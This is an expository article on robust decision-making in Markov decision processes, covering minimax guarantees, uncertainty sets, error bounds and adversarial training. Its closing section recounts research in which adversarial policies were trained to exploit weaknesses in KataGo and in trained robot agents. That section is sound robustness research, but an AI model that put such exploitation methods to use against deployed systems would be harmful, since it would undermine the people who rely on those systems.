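# Why worst-case robustness guarantees extend only as far as the modeled uncertainty set

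## What a worst-case guarantee says

Robust decision-making, a subject in decision theory, control engineering and machine learning, deals with choosing actions when nobody knows exactly how the world will respond to them. The designer of a robust system writes down a set of possibilities, such as every slip rate between 5 and 10 percent for a robot's wheels, or every strategy that the rules of a game allow an opponent, and then looks for the behavior whose worst result across that set is as good as possible. This is called a minimax choice, or max-min when the result is measured as a gain. The choice guarantees that, whichever member of the set is the real one, the average result will be no worse than a number the designer can compute beforehand.

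A worst-case guarantee is conditional. It applies only if the actual conditions fall within the modeled uncertainty set.

### Markov decision processes

Most of the theory models decisions over time as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states the system can be in, the available actions, numerical rewards for what happens at each step, and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities, usually written P, give the chance of landing in each next state after taking a given action in a given state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there.

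A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. It may look only at the current state, or it may use everything the agent has observed so far. Running a policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return adds them up with a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which shrinks later rewards:

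J(π, P) = expected value of ( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … )

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 3.5. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance at each step that the process stops and gives no further reward. Because transitions are random, two runs of the same policy can give very different totals, and J is the average over all possible runs.

If the designer knows P, the best policy can be a plain table with one action per state, and standard algorithms compute it. Grand-Clément (2026) reviews this classical result in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

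### The uncertainty set and the imagined opponent

In practice, the designer estimates P from a limited record of past transitions, or builds a simulator with approximate values for friction and mass. The result is a nominal model, the designer's single best estimate. A policy tuned to this model may do badly in an environment that differs only slightly from it. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Panaganti and Kalathil (2022) prove that, in the worst case, a policy optimized for the nominal model alone can do as badly as one that acts at random, where a robust policy would have done much better.

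The remedy is to replace the single estimate with an uncertainty set U, the set of dynamics, disturbances or opponents over which the designer takes the worst case. A simple version contains every P whose entries all lie within some small distance ε of the nominal ones. The robust problem is then

maximize over π the minimum over P in U of J(π, P).

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) calls the search for the most damaging P the inner problem and the search for the policy the outer problem. The inner minimum is the policy's robust value, and a policy with the highest robust value is a minimax policy.

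This is a zero-sum game in which one player picks π to maximize J and the other picks P from U to minimize it. Researchers call the second player the adversary, or sometimes Nature. The adversary is a way to find the lowest value of J over the set, and it works even when nothing in the environment is hostile, such as when a robot has to walk on a floor that may be slippery.

The mathematics of such games goes back to von Neumann's *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928), which proved the minimax theorem. In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, where both sides may randomize, the highest expected payoff one player can guarantee by committing first equals the lowest to which the other can hold that player. Satia and Lave's *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (1973) applied the max-min idea to MDPs and gave an algorithm for it. Bagnell,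 Ng and Schneider's *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems* (2001) modeled the search for the best policy against the worst model as a stochastic dynamic game and connected it with robust control in engineering. The modern form came with Iyengar's technical report *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), published in a journal in 2005, and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005). Panaganti and Kalathil date the framework to the two 2005 papers, while Grand-Clément dates it to 1973. The earlier date looks right for the problem itself. The later work added a statistical account of where the set comes from. Iyengar complains that his predecessors, including Satia and Lave and Bagnell's group, confined P to a region fixed in advance without discussing how to construct it.

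### What the robust value guarantees

The guarantee follows directly from the definition of a minimum. If m is the minimum of J(π, P) over U, then J(π, P) is at least m for every P in U. Iyengar pairs this lower bound with an upper bound, the "optimistic value", which is the policy's return under the most favorable member of U. If the true P is in U, the true expected return lies between the two bounds.

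The lower bound is also tight in the ordinary case, where the set is compact (closed and bounded, like an interval that includes its endpoints). Grand-Clément shows that some member of such a set gives exactly the minimum return, so the designer cannot guarantee a higher return for the same policy and set.

The guarantee assumes that the true P is in U. Panaganti and Kalathil list this among the framework's assumptions, and the optimization does not check it. Statistics can make the assumption more or less believable. Suppose the designer builds U from random data by a method that captures the true P in 95 percent of data sets. Then the computed robust value holds in at least 95 percent of them, because it holds whenever U contains the true P. Grand-Clément sets this as an exercise, for a true P that stays constant while the data are collected. The share can be higher than 95 percent because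 a policy may do well even when U does not contain the true P. This statistical guarantee also requires data from the same environment in which the policy will run.

### Two routes

A small example shows how much work the set does. A robot has to carry a part across a workshop. The short route crosses a wet patch: the robot earns 10 if it gets across and loses 50 if it slips, which happens with probability p. The long route is dry and pays 2 for certain. As an MDP this has one decision and then it is over, so the discount factor plays no part. The short route's expected return is

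10(1 − p) − 50p = 10 − 60p.

| Slip probability p | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the designer believes that p lies in [0.05, 0.10]. The worst case for the short route is p = 0.10, where its expected return is 4. The long route's expected return is 2 for every p in this range. The minimax policy is therefore the short route, with a guaranteed expected return of 4 and an optimistic value of 7.

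If the set is instead [0.05, 0.15], the adversary picks 0.15 and the short route's average drops to 1. The minimax policy is then the long route, which guarantees 2. Randomizing between the routes does not help, because at p = 0.15 any probability given to the short route lowers the average.

The floor, the robot and the payoffs are the same in both calculations, and the decision changed only because the designer moved the upper end of the interval. The lower end doesn't affect the choice. The robot crosses the wet patch if the upper end is below about 0.133, the value of p at which 10 − 60p equals 2, and takes the long way round if it is above.

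The guarantee of 4 applies to the average reward per trip. At p = 0.10, a hundred trips by the short route yield about ninety rewards of 10 and ten losses of 50, for a total of about 400, or 4 per trip. "Worst case" here means the worst slip probability in the set, so a robot that follows the minimax policy will still fall occasionally. A designer who cannot tolerate a single fall needs a different objective.

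Caution can also reduce earnings when the true p lies inside the set. If p is really 0.05, the designer who used the wider interval earns 5 less per trip. The designer could instead train for a good average over the interval, roughly as engineers do in domain randomization, which varies a simulator's settings during training. Herremans and colleagues point out that this optimizes the average case, not the worst case. Here the two aims conflict. If every p in [0.05, 0.15] is equally likely, the average slip probability is 0.10, the short route earns 4 on average, and training on the average picks that route, which the minimax calculation rejected. The better choice depends on whether the designer trusts the equal weights, which a minimax designer would rather not rely on.

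### The moves belong to the guarantee

A worst-case guarantee depends on the uncertainty set and also on when the adversary moves and what it may do on each move. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui distinguish two games against an adversary called Nature. In the first, Nature picks the transition probabilities once and they stay fixed. In the second, Nature may pick new ones from the same set at every step. The second adversary can do everything the first can and more, so the guarantee against it is equal or lower. For the second game, they prove that the value is the same whether the controller plays first, Nature plays first, or the two alternate.

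The difference between the two games can be large. An example from Grand-Clément can be pictured as a machine with two buttons. One button leads to a room that gives a reward of 1, the other to a room that gives nothing, and from either room the player returns to the buttons. The player does not know which button is which. A policy that ignores experience can do no better than press at random, which reaches the rewarding room half the time. A policy with memory presses at random once, sees where it ended up, and from then on always presses the right button. With γ = 0.9, the first policy guarantees a return of about 2.4 and the second about 4.3. That gain depends entirely on the wiring staying fixed. If the adversary may switch between the same two wirings before every press, what the player learned is useless and no policy can guarantee more than 2.4.

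Game theorists use exploitability to measure how far a strategy falls short of the best available guarantee in a given game. It is how much more a best-responding opponent wins against that strategy than against an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is a minimax policy whose uncertainty set contains every strategy the rules allow the opponent. Equilibrium is the baseline because some games favor one seat, and a player in the other seat loses on average even with perfect play. A strategy with zero exploitability is called "unexploitable".

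Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. Someone who plays each move at random a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent, so their exploitability is zero. Someone who plays rock 40 percent of the time and the other moves 30 percent each can be exploited by an opponent who always plays paper. That opponent wins 40 percent of rounds and loses 30 percent, so the exploitability is 0.1 points per round. Zero exploitability guarantees only a minimum average result, and the even mixture still only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock.

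If the game gains a fourth move, the well, then rock and scissors lose to it by falling in, and paper beats it by covering it. An opponent who always plays the well beats the even mixture of rock, paper and scissors in two rounds out of three on average and loses the other, a gain of a third of a point per round. The claim that the mixture is unexploitable still holds for the three-move game, but not for this one. The equilibrium strategy with four moves is to play paper, scissors and well a third of the time each and never play rock.

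## Why the guarantee stops at the edge of the set, and how much carries over

Any worst-case guarantee can fail the way the even mixture fails against the well, and the reasoning is short enough to write out:

1. The robust value is a lower bound on the policy's expected return for every P in the uncertainty set U.
2. Two environments outside U can give the same policy opposite results, one far above the robust value and one far below it.
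3. The environment in which the policy will run may lie outside U.

A designer cannot tell from the robust value alone how the policy will perform in the real environment. The designer also needs to know how that environment relates to U.

The first step holds by definition, but the other two are easier to dispute. One objection is that an environment just outside U can't be very different from one just inside it. Another is that, with enough data, the real environment is very unlikely to be outside U. Both are partly right, and one can calculate to what extent.

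### Larger values and missing events

In the workshop example, the designer believed that the slip probability p lay between 0.05 and 0.10, and the minimax policy took the short route, which guaranteed at least 4 per trip. Suppose someone spills oil on the wet patch and p rises to 0.30. The short route now yields 10 − 60 × 0.30 = −8. If p is instead 0.01, which is also outside the interval, the same policy earns 9.4. A designer who knows only that p is outside the interval cannot tell whether the policy will earn more or less than the guaranteed 4.

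Here the model had the right variable and the wrong range. The more cautious designer, who allowed p to go up to 0.15, sent the robot the long way round for a guaranteed 2. Suppose the long route drains an old battery, so that on 20 percent of trips the robot stops halfway, at a cost of 50. The expected return of the cautious policy is then

0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 50 = −8.4.

If the short route is within the battery's range, its expected reward would still have been at least 1 for every p up to 0.15. If the battery fails on the long route with probability q, that route's expected reward is 2 − 52q, which drops below 1 once q exceeds 1/52, or only about 2 percent.

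No value of p represents a dead battery. If the designer feels generally uneasy and widens the slip interval further, the minimax calculation will only favor the long route more strongly. It gives any event the designer left out a probability of zero, so it can favor the very actions whose risks were omitted.

The two cases also differ in what the designer can do beforehand. The formula 10 − 60p works for every p, so the designer can compute the loss at p = 0.30 without believing that value will ever occur, then decide how much safety margin to include. The designer can't do the same for the battery until someone thinks of it as a possible factor.

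### Environments close to the set

Each extra percentage point of slipping lowers the robot's reward by 0.6 per trip. At p = 0.11 the short route still yields 3.4, so the reward falls gradually below the guaranteed 4 past the edge of the interval. In a problem with many steps, small errors in the model accumulate, and the simulation lemma is the standard tool for bounding their effect. Kearns and Singh first proved it in 2002, according to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The lemma compares the returns of one policy in two environments that have the same states and actions.

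Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. The return then lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. Suppose also that the two environments, P and Q, give the same rewards, and that their next-state probabilities differ by at most e in L1 distance for every state-action pair. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. Moving one percentage point of probability from one next state to another gives a distance of 0.02, because one probability falls by 0.01 and another rises by 0.01.

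Let V_P(s) and V_Q(s) be the policy's expected returns from state s in the two environments, and let D be the largest gap between them over all states. The immediate rewards cancel, so the gap comes from what happens next:

V_P(s) − V_Q(s) = γ Σ (P(s′) − Q(s′)) V_P(s′) + γ Σ Q(s′) (V_P(s′) − V_Q(s′)),

where the sums run over next states s′, and P(s′) and Q(s′) are the chances of reaching s′ from s under the policy. The first sum is the cost of landing in different states. At most e/2 of the probability moves, and moving it changes the return by at most 1/(1 − γ) per unit, so this part is at most γe/(2(1 − γ)). The second sum averages the gaps one step later and is at most γD. Therefore

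D ≤ γe/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, which gives D ≤ γe/(2(1 − γ)²).

For γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the bound is 49.5 out of a possible 100. An e of 0.01 means the model misplaces half a percentage point of probability at each step, which most modelers would be glad to achieve. Above about e = 0.02, the bound exceeds 100 and is useless, because both returns already lie between 0 and 100.

The bound grows so fast because of the square in the denominator. With γ = 0.99, roughly a hundred steps matter, and an error at any of them can affect every later step. With γ = 0.9, the same e gives a bound of 0.45 out of 10, which is under 5 percent of the range instead of nearly half. Errors in the rewards do less harm. Errors of up to 0.01 add at most 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 out of 100 when γ = 0.99.

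Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the bound is much too pessimistic for large errors. The derivation charges a fresh e/2 of misplaced probability at every step, including for runs that have already gone astray, and over a long run it charges for more probability than there is. They instead track how much probability the two environments still share after t steps, which is at least (1 − e/2)ᵗ. The shared part earns the same rewards in both environments, and the rest loses at most 1 per step. Adding this up over all steps gives

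D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e/2)).

For γ = 0.99 the two bounds compare as follows:

| L1 error e | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.02 | 99.0 | 49.7 |
| 0.14 | more than 100 | 87.4 |

Nobody can improve on the right-hand column in general, because Lobel and Parr give an example with exactly this loss. Their example can be pictured as a machine that earns 1 at every step while it works. It never breaks in the model, but in reality it breaks permanently with probability e/2 at each step. With e = 0.01, the expected return falls from 100 to 66.9. If 1 − γ is read as the chance that the process stops at each step, the breakdowns raise that chance from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent, so the machine's expected running time falls by about a third.

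These figures are upper limits, so the actual difference may be smaller. The return does not change if the misplaced probability moves between equally good next states, or if the errors are in states the policy never reaches. The return can also be higher than expected. If the designer's model includes the breakdowns but the real machine never breaks, the policy earns 33.1 more than the model predicts.

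The bound also extends to robust policies. Suppose the real environment is outside U, but within L1 distance e of some member of U in every state-action pair. The policy earns at least its robust value m under that member, so it earns at least m minus the bound in the real environment. With γ = 0.99 and a robust value of 60, the policy is still guaranteed about 27 if the real environment is at distance 0.01 from the set. At distance 0.05 the bound is 71, which exceeds the robust value, so no guarantee remains. Environments outside U can therefore give a policy very different results, but one very close to U cannot reduce its value far below m. In long problems, "very close" means an error of one or two percent.

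To use this bound, the designer must know e, which describes an environment that nobody has modeled. The lemma also requires both environments to have the same states. If the robot's designer adds a state called "stranded", a 20 percent chance of battery failure is an L1 error of 0.4. Returns on the long route then range from −50 to 2, so the loss is at most 0.2 × 52 = 10.4, which is exactly the drop from 2 to −8.4. Until someone adds that state, there is no e to put into the formula. Lobel and Parr mention bisimulation metrics, which can compare MDPs with entirely different states, but someone must still write down both MDPs.

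An error bound that holds in every state-action pair is also hard to establish, since most data sets have many samples of some pairs and very few of others. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the lemma that uses the model's average error over the data and adds a term for how much the policy under evaluation differs from the policy that collected the data. If a workshop's records all came from robots on the short route, its model would have a small average error, but the added term would be large for any policy that takes the long route.

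### Environments no worse than the worst member

A guarantee also holds outside the set if the policy does at least as well in the real environment as in some member of the set, even if that environment is far from the set. If someone lays a rubber mat over the wet patch in the robot's path, the designer knows that p went down and that the guarantee of 4 still holds, even if p is now far below 0.05 and nobody has measured it.

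*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) proves a version of this for multi-step problems, using sets in which the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. The policy's robust value is a lower bound on its true return if, in every state, the average robust value of the next state is at least as high under the real probabilities as under the worst member of the set. This holds even if the real environment lies outside the set.

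The proof starts from the robust values and replaces the worst-case average in each state with the real one. By assumption, this doesn't lower any state's value, so repeating the replacement can't lower any value either. With repetition, the values converge to the true returns.

Suppose an action can lead to three next states with robust values 10, 5 and 0, and the nominal probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The set contains every distribution within L1 distance 0.2 of the nominal one. In the worst case, 0.1 of the probability moves from the best state to the worst, which lowers the average from 5.5 to 4.5. If the real probabilities are 0.6, 0 and 0.4, their distance from the nominal ones is 1.0, five times the set's radius, but their average is 6, so the condition holds in this state. If the real probabilities are 0.15, 0.5 and 0.35, the distance is only 0.3, but the average is 4 and the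 condition fails.

So the direction of the error can matter more than its size. The direction is easy to check when there is one slip probability and slipping is clearly bad. But in a large model, the designer would have to know, for every state the policy visits, whether the real environment shifts probability toward better or worse next states.

### Sets built from data

A designer can also try to choose U so that the real environment is unlikely to be outside it. Simeone (2026) explains in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that if one estimates an action's value by averaging over past data, the chance that the true value falls below the estimate tends to one half as the data grow. If one instead uses the action's worst-case value over a set that contains the real environment in 95 percent of data sets, that chance is at most 5 percent.

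The usual way to build such a set is to take the observed frequencies as the nominal model and draw a ball around them. An inequality by Weissman and colleagues from 2003 gives the radius. After n samples from one state-action pair with k possible next states, the L1 distance between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

√( (2/n) × ln(2ᵏ/δ) ).

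With ten next states, 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 9.93 and the radius for one state-action pair is about 0.14. To cover a whole model at 95 percent, the designer divides δ among the pairs. For ten states and four actions, which make 40 pairs, the radius rises to about 0.165 with 1,000 samples per pair. The radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so reducing it to 0.02 for a single pair takes about 50,000 samples. It also grows with the number of next states, reaching 0.38 for a single pair with a hundred next states and 1,000 samples.

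For γ = 0.99, a radius of 0.14 is about seven times the error at which the simulation lemma stops being useful. A designer who subtracted even the better of the two general bounds from the nominal return would give up 87 of a possible 100. Solving the robust problem never gives a worse guarantee than this and often gives a much better one, because it counts only the largest loss that a model in the set can cause for this policy in this environment.

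Suppose the robot has crossed the wet patch 1,000 times and slipped 75 times. Each crossing has only two outcomes, so the L1 radius is about 0.094. The slip probability can then be off by half of that, which puts it between roughly 0.028 and 0.122. The upper end is below 0.133, so the minimax policy takes the short route, with a guaranteed return of about 2.7.

The 95 percent figure accounts for bad luck in the sample, such as unusually few slips, but not for a change in the floor. If the 1,000 crossings took place in July and the robot is used in January, when boots carry in snow and p is 0.30, it earns −8 per trip. More July data would raise the guarantee without making it apply to January. After 100,000 crossings with 7,500 slips, the upper end of the interval would be about 0.08 and the guarantee 5.2, which is further from the January result than the original guarantee was.

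When the data do come from the right environment, sets of this kind tend to be larger than necessary. Suppose the machine that earns 1 per step has run for 1,000 steps without a breakdown. The general inequality allows a breakdown probability of up to 4.7 percent per step, which at γ = 0.99 gives a guaranteed return of about 18 out of 100. A direct calculation lowers the limit to 0.3 percent, because with any higher breakdown probability, a clean run of 1,000 steps would happen less than 5 percent of the time. With this lower limit, the guaranteed return is about 77.

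Petrik and Russell give two reasons for this waste. A confidence region protects every possible policy at the same time, and every possible way of valuing the next states. The designer will run only one policy and needs protection only for that one. Their algorithm therefore alternates between solving the robust problem and rebuilding the set around the state values that the solution produces.

The first test of the new algorithm used a single decision with five possible next states. At a nominal confidence of 95 percent, the computed lower bound should be too high about 5 percent of the time. It was never too high with the standard sets or with a Bayesian version built from a prior distribution, and it was too high about 5 percent of the time with the new algorithm. On two larger problems, one of them a model of controlling a growing species population, none of the robust methods ever gave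 a bound that was too high. These results suggest that a 95 percent set is usually more reliable than its nominal confidence. However, the first test drew the true environment from the same prior that the Bayesian methods used, so those methods had a correct prior, which a designer cannot count on in practice.

To keep the standard sets from growing too large in these tests, Petrik and Russell also treated any next state missing from the data as impossible. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples.

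Some designers tune the radius by trial and error instead of using statistics. Panaganti and Kalathil did this on FrozenLake, a test problem in which the agent crosses a slippery grid with holes in it. They computed a robust policy for each of 16 radii between 0.1 and 1.6, then tested each policy in games where a random action replaced the chosen one 10 to 50 percent of the time. The policy for radius 1.2 won most often. The distance cannot exceed 1 under the paper's definition, so this experiment presumably used the full L1 distance, which can reach 2, rather than half of it. A radius chosen this way suits the disturbances the designers tested, but it comes with no probability that the real environment is in the set.

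### Making the set larger

The designer can enlarge the set by extending the interval to include p = 0.30 or by adding battery failure to the model. Simeone notes that a larger set is more likely to contain the truth, but the certified value is lower. The table shows this tradeoff for the robot, where p is the slip probability on the short route and q is the probability of battery failure on the long one.

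| Uncertainty set | Short route, worst case | Long route, worst case | Minimax choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| p from 0.05 to 0.10, no battery failure | 4 | 2 | Short |
| p from 0.05 to 0.15, no battery failure | 1 | 2 | Long |
| p from 0.05 to 0.15, q from 0 to 0.20 | 1 | −8.4 | Short |
| any p, any q | −50 | −50 | No preference |

Each enlargement of the set up to the third row adds protection, and the guarantee stays positive. The robot changes its route twice, so adding possibilities affects which danger it avoids, not just how cautious it is. In the third row, it goes back to the wet patch because the designer has now thought of the battery.

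In the last row, the designer has ruled nothing out, so both routes, and any random mixture of them, have a worst case of −50. The guarantee holds in every environment with these outcomes and payoffs, but it is the same for every policy, including one that ignores the task. The designer might add a third action, leaving the part on its shelf for a reward of 0. That restores a preference only if the designer assumes that nothing bad can happen to the part there, which again excludes some environments.

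The same thing happens in problems with many steps. Suppose there is a state with zero reward and no way out. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi et al., 2025) assumes such a state to simplify the calculations. If U contains every possible set of transition probabilities, the adversary can send the agent into that state right after its first action, so no policy can guarantee more than its first reward.

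A worst-case guarantee is therefore useful only if the designer excludes some environments. The reason for excluding them has to come from outside the optimization, for example from data on the same environment, physics, or the rules of a game. Designers also choose sets that keep the calculation manageable, but that is no reason to think the excluded environments won't occur.

### Ties

When every policy has the same robust value, the minimax criterion gives no basis for choosing among them. Such ties also occur with moderate sets, and policies that tie in the worst case can have very different returns under other models. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state example. The agent starts in a state with no reward, and the goal is to reach a state with a reward of 1 per step. One action succeeds with probability x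 at each attempt and the other with probability 2x, where x can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case x is 0, so neither action ever works and every policy has a robust value of zero. For every other x, the second action is better. With γ = 0.9 and x = 0.1, always choosing the second action returns about 2.5, compared with 1.4 for always choosing the first.

They propose to break such ties by dominance. A policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every member of U and better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. They prove that at least one policy is both minimax and best-effort when the adversary chooses separately in each state. To find one, their algorithm first computes all the minimax policies. If there are several, it keeps those with the highest return under the most favorable member of U. If there is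 still a tie, it compares how quickly the returns change as the transition probabilities move away from the two extremes.

In practice, software may break the tie arbitrarily. Abate and colleagues tested PRISM, a widely used program for analyzing MDPs, on a grid where the agent has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible and sometimes slips and stays in place. Each direction had two actions, one with a fixed slip probability and one whose slip probability lay in an interval with that fixed value as its upper end. The two actions have the same worst case, but the interval action is never worse and usually better. On a grid of 100 squares, PRISM chose the interval action in 22 percent of squares when the input file listed it second and in 90 percent when it was listed first. Adding a second pass that optimized for the most favorable probabilities raised the figure to 100 percent in both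 cases. The extra pass increased the running time from about 2 seconds to 4 on this grid, and from 49 seconds to 54 on a grid of 10,000 squares.

This improvement takes little extra work, and there is little reason to skip it when the set is believable. It does not help when the set excludes nothing. For the robot with any p and any q, the short route is better when the floor is dry and the battery is bad, and the long route is better when the floor is wet and the battery is good. Neither route dominates the other, and no mixture dominates either of them, so every policy is best-effort and the tie remains.

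Dominance also holds only for the members of U, and outside U the dominated policy can do better. Suppose the fixed action on the grid slips 10 percent of the time and the designer believes the other action slips between 5 and 10 percent of the time. The best-effort policy then always uses the second action. If that action actually slips 20 percent of the time, the policy needs an average of 1.25 attempts per square, compared with 1.11 for the fixed action. A minimax policy without the tie-break might have chosen the fixed action and done better.

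## Failures inside the modeled game: when training did not find the worst case

The workshop robot's guarantee of 4 came from exact arithmetic, with the worst case at a slip probability of p = 0.10, the upper end of the interval. If a program instead searched for the worst case by trying a few values and got no higher than p = 0.07, it would report a guarantee of 10 − 60 × 0.07 = 5.8. On a floor with p = 0.10, the robot would still earn only 4 per trip. That floor is within the modeled set, so the guarantee is wrong because the search missed the worst case.

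By contrast, when someone spilled oil and p rose to 0.30, the guarantee of 4 was correct but did not apply. An observer who sees only the robot's losses can't tell the two failures apart, but they need different repairs. The designer needs a larger uncertainty set to cover the spill. Fixing the bad search requires improving the search itself, since a larger set would only give the program more places to miss the worst case.

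The theorems about minimax policies cover exact solutions. A neural network trained against an adversary only approximates an exact solution, and usually nobody can compute how far off it is.

### Simulated robots and a single adversary

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, trained simulated robots to move forward while a second neural network, the adversary, disturbed them. They used three standard test robots, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. The agent controlling the robot sent each joint a command between −1 and 1, and the adversary added a disturbance between −0.25 and 0.25. The adversary's reward was the negative of the agent's.

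One experiment repeated the training from different random starting points and then swapped the adversaries between runs. Agents trained against a single adversary scored well against their own and very badly against those from other runs. All the adversaries obeyed the same limits on their disturbances, so an exact minimax policy would have kept its guarantee against every one of them. A designer who looked only at the rewards at the end of training would have missed this failure.

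Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. A deterministic adversary always produces the same wind in the same situation, so the robot learns to lean into it. If the wind stops or changes direction, leaning can make the robot fall.

An example with invented payoffs shows why training goes wrong. Suppose a robot earns 10 if it leans into the wind and walks fast, loses 20 if it leans the wrong way and falls, and earns 4 in any wind if it walks slowly and upright. The minimax policy is the slow walk. But against a north wind alone, the robot does best to lean north. The adversary then does best to switch to a south wind, the robot learns to lean south, and the cycle can continue. As long as the robot faces one predictable wind at a time, it has no reason to learn the slow walk. If the wind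 comes from the north on half the trips and from the south on the other half, leaning either way averages −5 and the slow walk is best.

Von Neumann's theorem requires randomization for the same reason. If neither player randomizes, the robot can guarantee itself 4 by committing first, but an adversary that commits first cannot keep the robot below 10.

Adding random noise to the adversary's output doesn't solve this. If there is little noise, the robot can still lean against the average wind, and if there is a lot, the gusts cancel out over the trip. The robot needs to train against a wind that is steady within a trip but unpredictable from one trip to the next. Vinitsky and colleagues produced such a wind by training several adversaries at once and drawing one at random for each trip.

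Agents trained against three adversaries still performed well when the adversaries were swapped. That could also mean the adversaries were weaker, since the three had to share the same amount of training. To check, the researchers changed the robots' mass and friction. The table gives average rewards on the held-out tests, in which some body parts had high friction and others low. The last column shows results for domain randomization of mass and friction, without an adversary.

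| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against several adversaries helped Hopper much more than Ant, where it made almost no difference. In separate tests that varied Hopper's overall mass and friction, the reward was 1,182 after training with no adversary, 1,094 with one, and 2,039 with three. Domain randomization did best on two robots but badly on Half-Cheetah, where the agent learned to do well at low friction at the expense of all other conditions. With a different friction range, domain randomization did best on Half-Cheetah too.

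Vinitsky and colleagues think these changes in mass and friction are probably outside the uncertainty set, because their adversary can only alter joint commands. The tests therefore show how well the policies happened to transfer to conditions that no guarantee covers. The swap test stays inside the set, but it is mild because each substitute adversary had learned to disturb another agent.

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested trained agents by freezing them and training new adversaries against them. One test used Laser Tag, a game in which two players on a grid try to hit each other with light beams. Agents first trained by self-play, meaning against copies of themselves, for 25 million steps. New adversaries began to beat them after fewer than 15 million steps on average. Against agents trained with 80 opponents, adversaries needed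 almost twice as many steps, but they still won on average. Training each of these agents took about 80 times as much computation, because every opponent trained for as many steps as the agent.

In their other game, Simple Push, the attack on self-play agents failed until the researchers let the players send each other messages from a list of 50 symbols. The messages had no effect on movement or reward, and a perfect player would have ignored them, but they gave the adversary more ways to confuse an imperfect player. Training against two opponents removed most of this weakness, and going up to 16 brought no further gain. The number of opponents an agent needs depends on the game, and nobody has a formula for it.

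### Two attacks on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the game ends when both players pass. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time of these experiments, learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores possible continuations. "Visits" measure the amount of search by counting the positions the program examines per move.

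Every opponent who follows the rules of Go is inside the modeled uncertainty set. Idealized forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium, but Czempin and Gleave list reasons why real self-play may not reach one. Strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, learning can get stuck at a policy that is only locally optimal, and the network may be unable to represent the best policy.

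Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary started from a random network and played against frozen versions of KataGo, first early ones and then stronger ones. It learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its internal weights. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

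The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured a small corner and left stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, and the adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Human players would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and removed them, but the computer rules in force left them on the board, so KataGo got no points for the area around them. This adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, which plays about as well as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

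Some observers suspected that KataGo had simply followed human conventions. Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned off every option that makes it do so. KataGo's training varied the rules from game to game and gave the network the current rules as input. No rule set was more common in training than the one used in these matches. KataGo's author estimated that it accounted for a few percent of the training games, or up to 20 percent if nearly identical rules count. KataGo therefore lost at the game it was trained to play, though the loss matters little to someone who wants a partner for ordinary human Go. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) had reported a similar weakness in the scoring behavior of its own Go program. The paper suggests that such boards had appeared only at the very start of training and that the program had since forgotten that they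 lead to a loss.

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo by hand so that it could pass only when passing could no longer change the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They ran the same attack again and got a second adversary that used a completely different method. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a group of the adversary's, surrounded the ring from outside, and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often one move before.

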